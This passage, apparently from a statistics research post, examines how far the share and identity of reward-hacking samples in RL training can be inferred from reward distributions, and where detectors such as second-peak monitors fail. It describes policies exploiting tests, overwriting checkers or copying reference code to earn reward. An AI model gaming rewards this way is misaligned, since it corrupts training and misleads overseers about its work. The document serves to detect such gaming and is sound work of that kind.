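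Normality is most plausible for learned reward models, and Faria and Smith fitted pairs of normal curves to real scores from them. It is clearly false for pass/fail rewards and capped speedups. If the assumed family is wrong, the fit can be very wrong too. *Inference for mixtures of symmetric distributions* (Hunter, Wang and Hettmansperger, 2007) simulated data from two double-exponential curves, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than normal ones. The curves were centred at −1 and 1, with shares of 30% and 70%. A two-normal fit put the centres at −5.48 and 0.33 and gave the lower group a share of 0.6%. It seems to have used one component for a few outliers and the other for everything else.

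A larger sample would not necessarily have helped. Kitamura and Laage (2018) warn in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* that if the assumed component shapes are wrong, maximum likelihood estimates of a mixture may not approach the truth even with unlimited data.

### A perfect fit to the wrong groups

An analyst can detect a bad fit by comparing the fitted curve with the data. But a normal mixture can match f exactly, be the only normal mixture that does, and still divide the samples into the wrong groups.

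Suppose 60% of samples are honest failures with rewards distributed as N(0,1), 30% are honest successes distributed as N(4,1), and 10% are exploits that are also distributed as N(4,1). Then

f = 0.6 N(0,1) + 0.4 N(4,1).

By Teicher's theorem, no other mixture of normal distributions gives this f. With enough data, a two-component fit would recover this mixture and pass any goodness-of-fit test. An analyst who labelled the upper component as exploiting would report that 40% of samples exploit the reward. The true share is 10%, because three quarters of the samples in that component are honest.

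The theorem still holds, but this example violates its assumption because the honest group consists of two normal curves and so is not itself normal. We can't detect this from the rewards, because the formula for f is the same whether the honest successes are grouped with the failures or with the exploits.

### Two shifted copies of one shape

A weaker assumption does not specify the shape of the components. Suppose exploiting only adds a fixed amount to the reward, so that h is a copy of g shifted to the right. Bordes, Mottelet and Vandekerkhove (2006), in *Semiparametric estimation of a two-component mixture model*, and Hunter and colleagues independently proved that if their shape is symmetric, f determines the shape, the two centres and the share. The exceptions are shares of 0, 1/2 and 1.

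Symmetry is enough because it lets us check a proposed split. Each reward is a centre plus noise that is symmetric around zero, and the centre is a with probability 1 − w and b with probability w. If we subtract a second centre, drawn at random with the same probabilities, we are left with the noise plus the difference between two independent draws of the centre. That difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the result is symmetric around zero. If we use the wrong centres or the wrong share for the second draw, the result is lopsided. Hunter and colleagues used this to build an estimator, which finds the values that make the result as symmetric as possible. On the double-exponential data, it put the centres at −1.04 and 0.97 and the lower group's share at 33%, close to the true −1, 1 and 30%.

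When the two groups are equally common, f is itself symmetric and the argument fails. Hunter and colleagues give an example in which the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/4. These values can be split into {0, 2} and {4, 6} or into {0, 4} and {2, 6}, and in both splits the two groups are shifted copies of the same symmetric shape. If a policy's exploiting share rises from 1% to nearly 100% during training, it has to pass through 50%, and this method would be unreliable around that point.

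The assumption fits a few exploits quite well, such as the fixed bonus in CHERRL when the rewarded feature is unrelated to quality. The clean scores would also have to be symmetric around their average, which is unlikely if many responses score near the top of the scale. An analyst would not need symmetry if they already knew the shape of the clean score distribution, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before hacking began, since Yakowitz's list of identifiable families includes the shifted copies of any single known distribution.

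Most exploits probably don't work this way, because their rewards have a different spread from those of honest samples. Bordes and colleagues note that the model is generally not identifiable if the two groups can have different spreads.

### A known honest distribution

Developers who know about a loophole could build a copy of the training environment without the loophole and sample the policy there. If the rewards in this copy have the same distribution as honest rewards in the original environment, then g is known. We can then ask what f and g imply about w, without assuming anything about h.

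Since wh cannot be negative, f(r) is at least (1 − w)g(r) at every reward. Dividing by g(r) gives 1 − w ≤ f(r)/g(r). This holds at every reward, so it holds where the ratio is smallest:

w ≥ 1 − inf f/g,

where inf means the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. The bound is a minimum for the exploiting share. There is no corresponding maximum below 100%, since we can always set w = 1 and h = f. To get one, we would need to know h, in which case the same reasoning gives w ≤ inf f/h.

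The next table shows an example with three possible rewards and a true exploiting share of 30%. The analyst sees only the columns for g and f.

| Reward | Honest samples (g) | Exploiting samples (h) | All samples (f) | f/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Middle | 30% | 10% | 24% | 0.80 |
| High | 20% | 80% | 38% | 1.90 |

The smallest ratio is 0.76, so at least 24% of samples are exploiting. The bound misses the other 6 points because some exploits earn low and middle rewards, where they look like extra honest samples. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, show that the smallest share consistent with f and g is always

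w × (1 − inf h/g).

Here the lowest value of h/g is 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The bound equals the true share only if h/g falls to zero somewhere. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies this setting, in which one sample comes from a known group and another may contain something new. It proposes a condition called irreducibility, which here means that h is not itself a mixture containing some of g. If the exploiting rewards included a portion distributed exactly like honest rewards, comparing f with g would not reveal that portion.

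### Which anchor region pins down the share?

An anchor region is a range of rewards that only one group can reach. For example, only exploits can reach speedups beyond what any honest program could achieve. If 4% of samples fall in that range, w is at least 4%, but it could be much higher because other exploits could have ordinary speedups.

An honest-only region determines w exactly. If no exploits fall in a range A, then the fraction of all samples in A is (1 − w) times the fraction of honest samples in A, so

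w = 1 − f(A)/g(A).

Counting the lowest rewards may be a better way to measure how common exploits are than looking at the highest ones. With a pass/fail verifier, failures are an honest-only region by definition, because a sample must earn the reward to count as an exploit. If 40% of samples fail in the clean copy but only 30% fail in training, the formula gives an exploit share of w = 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 25%.

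That answer is right only if the policy exploits at random. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks. In the clean copy, it solves 60 and fails 40. In training, it solves the same 60, exploits the tests on 10 of the 40 it couldn't solve, and fails the other 30. The true share is 10%, but the formula still gives 25%. Among the 90 honest samples in training, 30 fail, which is 33% rather than 40%. The exploits removed hard tasks from the honest group, so the clean copy no longer gives the right g. Policies probably exploit more on tasks they can't solve, so this error could be large in practice. Attempts to use the closed loophole would also fail in the clean copy, which would distort g further.

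In the running example, with d = 2 and w = 5%, no range of rewards is strictly honest-only, but the range below 0 comes close, with half of the honest samples and only 2% of the exploiting ones. Treating this range as honest-only gives an estimate of 4.8% for w. With 10,000 samples and a perfectly known g, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. But if the true fraction of honest samples below 0 were 49% instead of the assumed 50%, the estimate would rise to 6.7%.

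### When the bound falls short

For normal components, Patra and Sen show that f and g determine w if and only if the exploiting rewards are no more spread out than the honest ones. Suppose both groups have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for honest rewards and 1.5 for exploiting ones. The lowest value of h/g is then 1/1.5, so the lower bound on w is only a third of its true value. If w is 30%, we can infer from f and g only that it is at least 10%. Patra and Sen note that the model becomes identifiable again if it is restricted to two normal components. This restriction gives 30% in the example, but the extra 20 points come entirely from assuming that h is normal.

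An analyst can't check irreducibility using rewards alone. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) that the observed distributions determine only the largest possible share of the known group. Whether the true share is smaller depends on the unknown group, which nobody observes separately. They add that finite samples can hardly show that a group never produces values in a given range, as an anchor region requires.

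Even when irreducibility holds, estimating the share may take an enormous amount of data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that in the worst case any estimator of the share converges arbitrarily slowly. If h/g approaches zero only at rewards that almost no sample earns, the data will contain little information about the true minimum. It then makes sense to report only a lower bound. Patra and Sen constructed one for continuous data that is valid at any sample size and needs no assumption about h, but it does need the correct g.

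A few audits can replace irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) shows that the share is still identifiable if we know the highest probability, within some range, that a sample belongs to the known group. This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that a sample with reward r is honest equals (1 − w)g(r)/f(r), so

1 − w = P(honest | r) × f(r)/g(r).

In the three-reward example, 35 of every 38 low-reward samples (92%) are honest. If audits of low-reward samples established this figure, the analyst could multiply it by the low-reward share, 0.76, to get an honest share of 0.70 and therefore the correct exploiting share of 30%.

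### Ranking samples without knowing the share

Even if f and g leave the share uncertain, they do determine which rewards are most suspicious. Blanchard and colleagues divide the mixture formula by g to get

f/g = (1 − w) + w(h/g).

When w is above zero, f/g increases with h/g. Sorting samples by f/g therefore gives the same order as sorting by h/g, which is the best possible ranking based on reward, even though the analyst never sees h or w.

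This ranking can also find exploits that earn ordinary rewards. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the usual approach, which flags samples where the known group is rare, is optimal only if the new group is spread evenly over the known group's range. A search for extreme rewards would miss kernels that copy the reference code and earn an ordinary reward of about 2, as in Liu and colleagues' example. But if 5% of samples earned about 2 in the clean copy and 12% did in training, the excess would show up as an f/g ratio of 2.4 at that reward.

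Membership probabilities depend on w, so the ranking alone doesn't determine them, but a lower bound on w gives a lower bound on each of them. In the three-reward example, w is at least 24%, so a high-reward sample has at least a 60% chance of being an exploit. The true probability is 63%. The analyst would know that high-reward samples are the most likely to be exploits and that most of them are, but not which ones.

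### Two batches with different exploiting shares

If no clean copy exists, a second batch can take its place, even if it also contains exploits. Suppose two batches have the same g and h but different exploiting shares, w₁ and w₂, with w₂ larger. Writing L for h/g, the ratio of their densities is

f₂/f₁ = [(1 − w₂) + w₂L] / [(1 − w₁) + w₁L].

The slope of this expression with respect to L has the same sign as w₂ − w₁, which is positive. So f₂/f₁ increases whenever h/g does, and both ratios rank samples in the same order. This result comes from particle physics, where *Classification without labels* (2017) used it to separate two kinds of event given only mixtures of them. The method trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart, then ranks individual samples by its scores.

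The following values are for the running example, with d = 2 and exploiting shares of 5% and 40%.

| Reward | h/g | f₂/f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 55 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,981 | 7.95 |

We can also find the shares from the two extremes of f₂/f₁. At very low rewards, the ratio approaches (1 − w₂)/(1 − w₁), which is 0.63 here, and at very high rewards it approaches w₂/w₁, which is 8. Solving these two equations gives 5% and 40%. If we had data only for rewards from 0 to 3 and used 0.68 and 6.1 as the extremes, we would get 5.8% and 36%. This method works only if neither g nor h contains any of the other. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls this condition mutual irreducibility and argues that it is both necessary and sufficient for identifying the shares and the components.

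Once the shares are known, simple subtraction recovers both components, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) sets out. In the present notation, the exploiting one is

h = [(1 − w₁)f₂ − (1 − w₂)f₁] / (w₂ − w₁).

The analyst must still know which batch contains more exploits. The textbook *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) makes the same point about physics data, where one of the two batches must be richer in signal. There can also be more than two groups, such as honest failures, honest successes and exploits. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several groups by using several batches, and recovered image categories without labels. An image contains far more information than a single reward, so this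 result may not carry over to rewards.

### Why two checkpoints are a poor pair

An early and a late checkpoint from the same training run can be a misleading pair of batches. Exploitation often becomes more common during training, but g and h change too. Suppose a policy never exploits the reward but improves, so that its rewards move from N(0,1) to N(1,1). Then f₂/f₁ is e^(r − 0.5), and the method ranks the policy's best honest samples as the most suspicious.

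The ideal policy under a KL penalty has a reward distribution proportional to e^(r/β)f(r), where f(r) is the starting distribution. Dividing by f(r) leaves e^(r/β) times a constant. This ratio is the same function of reward whatever g, h and w are, so it contains no information about the groups, and ranking samples by it is the same as ranking them by reward.

Ranking by reward happens to be right in the running example, where h/g always increases with reward. It is wrong for the steadier exploit described earlier, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. There, h/g peaks at about 29 near a reward of 2.7 and falls to 0.008 at a reward of 5. Comparing the two checkpoints would rank a sample at 5 as more suspicious than one at 2.7, although the sample at 5 is almost certainly honest.

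A third checkpoint can be used to test whether the components have moved. If g and h are fixed, every batch is a mixture of the same two curves, so the third density must be a weighted combination of the first two. With exploiting shares of 5%, 40% and 20%, for example, f₃ must equal 0.57f₁ + 0.43f₂ at every reward. If no single pair of weights works across all rewards, the components have moved or there are more than two groups. Even if the test passes, the two groups may not be honest and exploiting samples. A policy that only becomes more likely to solve each task could also produce mixtures of two fixed curves, one for failures and one for successes.

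Sampling a single checkpoint under two conditions may work better, for instance with and without an instruction to leave the tests alone. The policy would have the same abilities in both batches, although the instruction might also affect how it does honest work.

Kitamura and Laage allow the components to move as some measured quantity changes, provided that each keeps its shape and the two move by different amounts. Task difficulty might be a suitable quantity, because honest rewards fall as tasks get harder, whereas a program that overwrites its checker earns the same reward on any task. One of their results also allows the share to vary with the measured quantity, which matters if policies exploit more on hard tasks. The fixed-shape requirement is harder to meet, since honest rewards tend to bunch near the maximum on easy tasks. Training progress would be a worse choice than difficulty,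 because under the ideal formula two normal components with equal variances move by the same amount.

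## How many exploiting samples can be picked out when the two groups overlap?

Even if the reward distribution has only one possible split and an analyst knows w, g and h exactly, the correct membership probability for many samples will be far from both 0 and 1.

### The best rule when the mixture is known

Flagging a sample when its membership probability is above one half assigns it to its more likely group, so no other rule based on reward has a lower expected number of errors. Aragam and colleagues call the resulting division the Bayes optimal partition.

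In the running example with an exploiting share of 5%, honest samples outnumber exploiting ones by 19 to 1. The membership probability therefore exceeds one half where h(r) is more than 19 times g(r). For two normal curves with standard deviation 1, h/g equals e^(dr − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives dr − d²/2 > ln 19, so the rule flags samples with

r > d/2 + ln(19)/d.

The first term is the midpoint between the two means, which would be the threshold if the groups were equally common. The second term raises the threshold because exploits are rare, and raises it most when the groups are close together.

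| Separation (d) | Threshold | Exploits found | Flagged samples that are exploits | Errors per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 0.7% | 57% | 49.9 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 32% | 71% | 40.5 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 70% | 85% | 21.3 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 90% | 94% | 8.1 |

The last column counts both missed exploits and wrongly flagged honest samples. Flagging nothing would produce 50 errors per 1,000 samples, and at d = 1 the best possible rule is barely better. In a batch of 10,000 samples, it would flag about six and miss 496 of the 500 exploits.

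The thresholds at d = 2 and d = 3 are nearly the same, and nearly the same number of honest samples score above each. The rule picks out more than twice as many exploits at d = 3 because more of them score above the threshold. These figures apply whether or not the reward distribution has a second peak.

### Choosing a different cut-off

One half is the right cut-off only if a missed exploit is as bad as a false alarm. If a missed exploit is c times as bad, the analyst should flag every sample whose membership probability is above 1/(1 + c). The next table shows the effect of the cut-off at d = 2, again with a 5% exploiting share.

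| Flag if membership probability exceeds | Exploits found | Flagged samples that are exploits | Share of all samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 89% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 71% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 45% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 31% | 11.7% |

Finding 90% of the exploits would mean flagging 27% of all samples, and five in six of those would be honest. The flagged samples could still be useful for auditing, since checking only them cuts the work by almost three quarters, but deleting them from training would be a poor choice because it would remove nearly a quarter of the honest samples.

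Geneticists face the same trade-off when they test thousands of genes and expect only a few to be related to a disease. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes the test results as a mixture of a large "null" group of unrelated genes and a small non-null group. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a gene with a given result is null. For a policy sample with a given reward, the equivalent is one minus the probability that the sample belongs to the exploiting group.

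The ordinary false discovery rate is the average of the local rate over all flagged samples, and the two can differ a lot. At d = 2 with a cut-off of one half, 29% of the flagged samples are honest, but a sample just above the cut-off has a 50% chance of being honest. In *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron accepts a suggestion that analysts use the ordinary rate to choose a list and the local rate to grade how certain each item on it is.

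Cai (2008) made that suggestion in *Comment* and also argues against the common practice of ranking results by p-value. Here, a sample's p-value is the probability that an honest sample scores at least as high. In the running example, ranking by p-value gives the same order as ranking by local rate. The orders differ for the steadier exploit described earlier, where a reward of 5 has a smaller p-value than a reward of 2.7 but is much less likely to come from an exploit.

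Efron reports genes with a local rate of at most 0.20, a cut-off he describes as subjective. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, he estimated that about 422 were non-null, but only 51 genes met the cut-off. Most of the other non-null genes had test results that were more likely to come from a null gene. Efron would expect a repeat of the study to produce another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

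He also measured the average local rate among the non-null genes, which was 0.68. The corresponding average in the running example at d = 2 is 0.64, so even with perfect knowledge of the mixture, exploiting samples get a 64% probability of being honest on average.

### Counting exploits is easier than naming them

Overlap interferes much less with estimating the exploiting share than with picking out individual exploits. If g and h are known, 10,000 samples at d = 2 give an estimate of a 5% share with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points if every sample were correctly labeled. The analyst could therefore report roughly 500 exploits in the batch, with a standard error of about 40, but could identify only a third of them at 71% precision.

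This accuracy depends on knowing the honest distribution. Efron tested this in simulations with 1,500 results, 10% of them non-null. At a point where the true local rate was 0.12, the standard error of the estimates was about 8% of that value when the null distribution was known, and about 25% when its mean and spread had to be estimated.

Assuming the wrong null distribution can be worse. In a breast cancer study where the central peak of the data was wider than the standard normal curve, Efron's analysis identified 107 genes using the standard normal as the null, and none after he estimated the null from the centre of the data. In an HIV study where the peak was narrower than the standard normal curve, the same change raised the number from 22 to 180.

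A small error in the assumed spread of honest rewards also matters in the running example. Suppose the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 1.1. At d = 2, the threshold of 2.47 would then flag nearly twice as many honest samples as expected, and the share of flagged samples that are exploits would fall from 71% to 58%.

Correlation between results can cause errors of this kind. Efron shows that even if every null result follows the standard normal distribution, correlation can make the spread within one dataset noticeably wider or narrower. Policy samples for the same prompt are likely to be correlated because they share its difficulty. A batch with many samples from a few prompts may therefore have a different spread from the one the analyst measured elsewhere.

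### Why close components are hard to estimate

When the analyst doesn't know the components, very different mixtures can look almost the same. The next table shows two such mixtures, rescaled from an example in Heinrich and Kahn (2018), *Strong identifiability and optimal minimax rates for finite mixture estimation*. Every component has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
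| Exploiting share | 50% | 20% |
| Honest mean | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Exploiting mean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Overall mean | 0 | 0 |
| Overall variance | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of r³ | 0 | 0.19 |

The mean and variance of the rewards are identical, so the analyst has to rely on finer details of the shape of the distribution. The first difference is in the average cube of the reward, which measures lopsidedness. This difference reaches three standard errors with about 3,000 samples, but would need about 120,000 if all four component means were half as far from zero.

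When the components are already very close, each halving of the distance between them requires about 64 times as many samples. Halving the distance shrinks the difference in the average cube by a factor of 8, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so the sample must grow by a factor of 8².

In most statistical problems, the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of samples. Chen (1995), in *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Finite Mixture Models*, gave a slower rate of n^(−1/4) for mixtures whose number of components is uncertain. Heinrich and Kahn found that the proof mistakenly left out the case where two distinct components approach the same point. The correct worst-case rate for two components that may nearly coincide is n^(−1/6).

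More generally, Heinrich and Kahn proved a rate of n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2)) for fitting up to m components when the true distribution is close to a mixture of only m₀. When a three-component mixture is close to a single component, the rate is n^(−1/10). This could happen if honest failures, honest successes and exploits all earned similar rewards.

These results assume that each component has a single unknown parameter, such as its mean. *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians* (Hardt and Price, 2014) covers two normal components whose means and variances are all unknown. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to estimate the means to within a fraction ε of the overall standard deviation is proportional to ε^(−12).

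The power of 12 arises because two such mixtures can have the same first five moments, which are the averages of r, r², r³, r⁴ and r⁵. Hardt and Price recount that in 1894 the statistician Karl Pearson fitted two normal curves to measurements of crabs and found two valid mixtures that matched the first five moments. He used the sixth to choose between them. When the components are close, the difference in the sixth moment is proportional to the sixth power of the distance between them. Because of sampling error, the number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, which gives the twelfth power.

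| What is being fitted | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Two well-separated components | 4 times as many |
| Two nearly coincident components, known variances | 64 times as many |
| Three nearly coincident components, known variances | 1,024 times as many |
| Two nearly coincident components, unknown variances | 4,096 times as many |

The rates describe how the required sample size grows but leave out constant factors, so they do not give the sample size needed for a particular batch. Hardt and Price also assume that neither component's share is close to zero, so rare exploits could require still more data.

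The slow rates apply to the worst case. Heinrich and Kahn show that for any fixed mixture, the error can eventually shrink at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, but only at very large sample sizes when the components are close. Hardt and Price find that the usual rate also returns once the means are separated by a fixed fraction of the overall standard deviation.

So slow estimation is mainly a problem when d is well below 1, where recovery is already hopeless at a 5% share. It mainly harms estimates of the share, as mixtures A and B show. Heinrich and Kahn advise experimenters to choose measurements that keep the peaks far apart, even if this leaves far fewer data points. For reward data, a score that separates the two groups better would probably help more than a larger batch.

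A fit can also find two groups when only one exists. Chen and Li (2009), in *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models*, analysed EM fits of two normal components with a shared, unknown variance to data from a single normal distribution. If the fit starts from equal shares, the errors in the two fitted means shrink only as n^(−1/8), where n is the number of samples. For 10,000 samples, the errors are about 0.3 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors. A batch of entirely honest samples could therefore produce two visibly different means, and a test for a second component has to allow for this.

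### Rare exploits can be detectable but not identifiable

When exploits are rare and the batch is large, detecting that exploits are present is much easier than picking them out. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated batches of a million values in which 0.1% came from N(2,1) and the rest from N(0,1). This corresponds to 1,000 exploits with d = 2.

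They used a statistic called higher criticism. For each of many levels, they counted the values above it, subtracted the number expected if every value came from N(0,1), and divided by the standard deviation of that count. The statistic is the largest of these results. In 100 repetitions, its values were well separated between batches with and without the extra component.

The counts above a reward of 4 show why this works. If every sample were honest, about 32 would score above 4. The exploits add about 23, bringing the total to roughly 54 after rounding, which is four standard deviations above the expected count. The excess is strong evidence of exploitation, but more than half of the samples above 4 are honest.

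Recovery is far worse. When exploits make up 0.1% of samples, the membership probability reaches one half at a threshold of 4.45. Only about 7 of the 1,000 exploits exceed it, along with about 4 honest samples.

### The detection and recovery boundaries

Statisticians have worked out how large d must be for detection as the number of samples grows and exploits become rarer. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the result to Yuri Ingster and, independently, to Jiashun Jin. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, proved that higher criticism succeeds whenever d exceeds this minimum, even when d and w are unknown.

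A rough calculation gives the boundary. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the number of exploits above a level t is nwe^(−(t − d)²/2), and the random variation in the number of honest samples above it is √n e^(−t²/4). The ratio of the two is largest at t = 2d, where it equals √n we^(d²/2). The excess stands out from the noise if this ratio is large, which requires

d² > 2 ln(1/w) − ln n.

The best level to check is therefore twice the exploiting mean. Few exploits score that high, but honest samples become rare even faster.

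This formula applies when the number of exploits is between about n^(1/4) and n^(1/2), or between 10 and 100 in a batch of 10,000. If there are fewer, the level 2d is too high for any samples to reach, and the condition becomes

d > √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln(nw)).

The first term is roughly the highest reward among n honest samples, and the second is roughly how far the highest reward among nw exploits is above the exploiting mean. Detection then requires the highest exploit reward to exceed the highest honest reward. Donoho and Jin show that looking only at the highest reward is enough in this very rare case, but is less sensitive than higher criticism when exploits are more common.

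Recovery has a higher boundary, which follows from the threshold used earlier. When w is small, the membership probability reaches one half at about d/2 + ln(1/w)/d. This threshold equals the exploiting mean when

d² = 2 ln(1/w).

The rule misses most exploits at a smaller separation and finds most of them at a larger one. For a batch of 10,000 samples, the two boundaries are as follows.

| Exploits in the batch | Detection possible from | Recovery possible from |
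|---|---|---|
| 80 | d = 0.7 | d = 3.1 |
| 40 | d = 1.4 | d = 3.3 |
| 10 | d = 2.1 | d = 3.7 |
| 4 | d = 2.6 | d = 4.0 |

In *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021) measured recovery error as the false discovery rate plus the proportion of real signals missed. They found the exact boundary between settings where this total can approach zero and settings where it cannot. A method based on estimated local false discovery rates reaches the boundary without needing the share of real signals as an input.

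They also proved that missed signals account for most of the error at the boundary. The example with 40 exploits shows the same imbalance. At d = 3.3, the best rule finds about 20 of the 40 and wrongly flags only about 4 of the 9,960 honest samples. Finding 36 of the 40 would take a separation of about 4.8.

The detection figures are too optimistic for a batch of this size, because the theory describes what happens as n grows without limit. With 40 exploits at d = 1.4, the expected excess stays below 0.7 standard deviations at every level, so no one could reliably detect it. At d = 2.5, about 2 honest samples and 6 exploits would score above 3.5, a noticeable excess. The practical gap between detection and recovery is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

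Donoho and Jin warn that the number of samples needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one of their calculations, the share of shifted samples was n^(−1/2) and the shift was well above the theoretical minimum. Even with ten billion samples, the expected signal was 2.29, below the approximate detection threshold of 2.50.

Collecting more samples helps with detection but does not move the recovery boundary, which depends on w and not on n. Suppose 0.4% of a million samples are exploits, with d = 1. They raise the average reward by 0.004, which is four standard errors, so an analyst who knew the average reward of honest samples to within about 0.001 could tell that something was wrong. But the best rule for picking out individual exploits would almost certainly flag none of the 4,000.

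## Does a second peak in the rewards show exploitation?

Plotting the rewards and looking for a second peak is a simple way to check for a second group of samples. rlwatch, an open-source training monitor, does this automatically and warns of reward hacking when it finds a second peak. The method is unreliable because exploiting samples often don't form a peak of their own, and honest samples often form two peaks.

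Judging by eye whether a plot has two peaks is especially risky. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) describes twelve histograms, each showing 50 random values from a single normal distribution. About eight were irregular enough to look as if they had two peaks. A multimodality test checks whether the evidence for a second peak is stronger than chance would produce.

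### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measured how far a sample is from having a single peak. Their test uses the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of samples that score r or less for each reward r. When a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes it steepen again. The test has three steps:

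1. Sort the rewards and draw their cumulative curve, F.
2. Among all single-peaked distributions, find the one whose cumulative curve G stays closest to F. The largest vertical distance between F and this G is called the dip.
3. Draw many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and compute the dip of each. The p-value is the fraction of them with a dip at least as large as the observed one.

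Suppose half of the rewards are 0 and half are 1. F jumps from 0 to 0.5 at a reward of 0 and from 0.5 to 1 at a reward of 1. As MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) explains, a single-peaked G can jump in only one place. If G jumps at 1, it must be continuous at 0, and it is closest to F there when it passes halfway up F's jump, missing F by 0.25. This is the largest dip any data can have.

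The uniform distribution is a deliberately hard reference because it counts as single-peaked but is flat, so chance easily produces small bumps and valleys in a sample. The R Project (2024) simulated samples of 100 uniform values, and 5% of them had a dip above 0.051. For 200 values, a formula from MIT gives a 5% cut-off of about 0.037.

Rewards with a distinct peak should produce false alarms much less than 5% of the time. Skewness doesn't cause them. The R Project also tested 301 extremely skewed values from a single-peaked distribution and got a dip of 0.007 and a p-value of 1. A mixture model could easily fit a spurious second group to such skewed values.

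The drawback of the dip test is its low sensitivity. Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, got a p-value of 0.002 for the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which have two obvious peaks. But in an example from the manual for Mächler's software, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the result is usually not significant for two groups of 50 values that are three standard deviations apart.

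### The bandwidth and excess-mass tests

Silverman's bandwidth test places a bell curve over each reward and adds the curves together. Widening the curves merges the peaks in the sum, and the test finds the smallest width, or bandwidth, that leaves only one peak. This width is large when the rewards form two well-separated groups. The analyst checks whether it is larger than chance would explain by drawing new samples from the single-peaked curve and smoothing each with the same width. The p-value is the fraction of these samples that show more than one peak.

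The same single-peaked curve can replace the uniform distribution as the reference for the dip test. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments* (Clifton, Braun and Abrams, 2018) tried this on measurements of animal ornaments, which in some species come in a large and a small form. The p-value fell from 0.034 to 0.0012 for the antler lengths of 242 roe deer, and from 0.19 to 0.053, just short of significance, for the plumage colour of 62 birds.

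The excess-mass test draws a horizontal line across the density curve and counts only the probability above it. For example, in an equal mixture of two normal curves with d = 3, each peak has about 0.033 of probability above a line at height 0.165. Two separate intervals therefore capture about 0.066. A single interval captures only about 0.033, because extending it over the second peak adds 0.033 but also subtracts about 0.033 for the valley, where the curve is below the line. The test statistic is the largest difference, across all line heights, between the probability captured by two intervals and by one.

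For a single score such as a reward, this statistic is exactly twice the dip. The dip of this mixture is therefore about 0.0165, well below the cut-off of 0.051 for 100 samples. This explains why the example in Mächler's manual is rarely significant. Versions of the excess-mass test differ from the dip test mainly in how they calculate the p-value. In *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering*, Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2014) call one of these versions more refined but use the dip test for simplicity.

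### Two groups can make one peak

All of these tests detect peaks, so they miss any group that doesn't produce one. In the running example with equal shares, a second peak appears only when d is greater than 2. Schilling and colleagues give a short proof. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. When d is greater than 2, the midpoint between the two means is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upward there and their sum has a valley. When d is less than 2, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and their sum has a single peak there.

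For unequal shares, we can find the condition by setting the slope of f to zero, which gives

ln((1 − w)/w) = dr − d²/2 + ln((d − r)/r).

Two peaks have a valley between them, so this equation must have three solutions for r. If d is 2 or less, the right-hand side falls steadily as r goes from 0 to d, so there is only one solution. If d is greater than 2, the right-hand side falls, rises and falls again, turning at the two points where r(d − r) = 1. There are three solutions when the left-hand side lies between the values at those turning points. Writing s for √(d² − 4), this means

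|ln((1 − w)/w)| < ds/2 − 2 ln((d + s)/2).

The next table shows the smallest separation that satisfies this condition. The best rule flags samples with a membership probability above one half, and the last column shows how many exploits it finds at that separation.

| Exploiting share | Second peak appears above | Exploits found at that separation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | d = 2.0 | 84% |
| 30% | d = 2.7 | 85% |
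| 20% | d = 3.0 | 85% |
| 10% | d = 3.3 | 84% |
| 5% | d = 3.6 | 83% |
| 1% | d = 4.1 | 82% |

An analyst who knew the mixture could identify more than four fifths of the exploits by the time a second peak appears, whatever share of the samples they make up. When d = 3 and exploits make up 5% of the samples, the distribution has only one peak, but the best rule still finds 70% of them. An analyst who waits for a second peak will therefore miss many cases where recovery would work fairly well.

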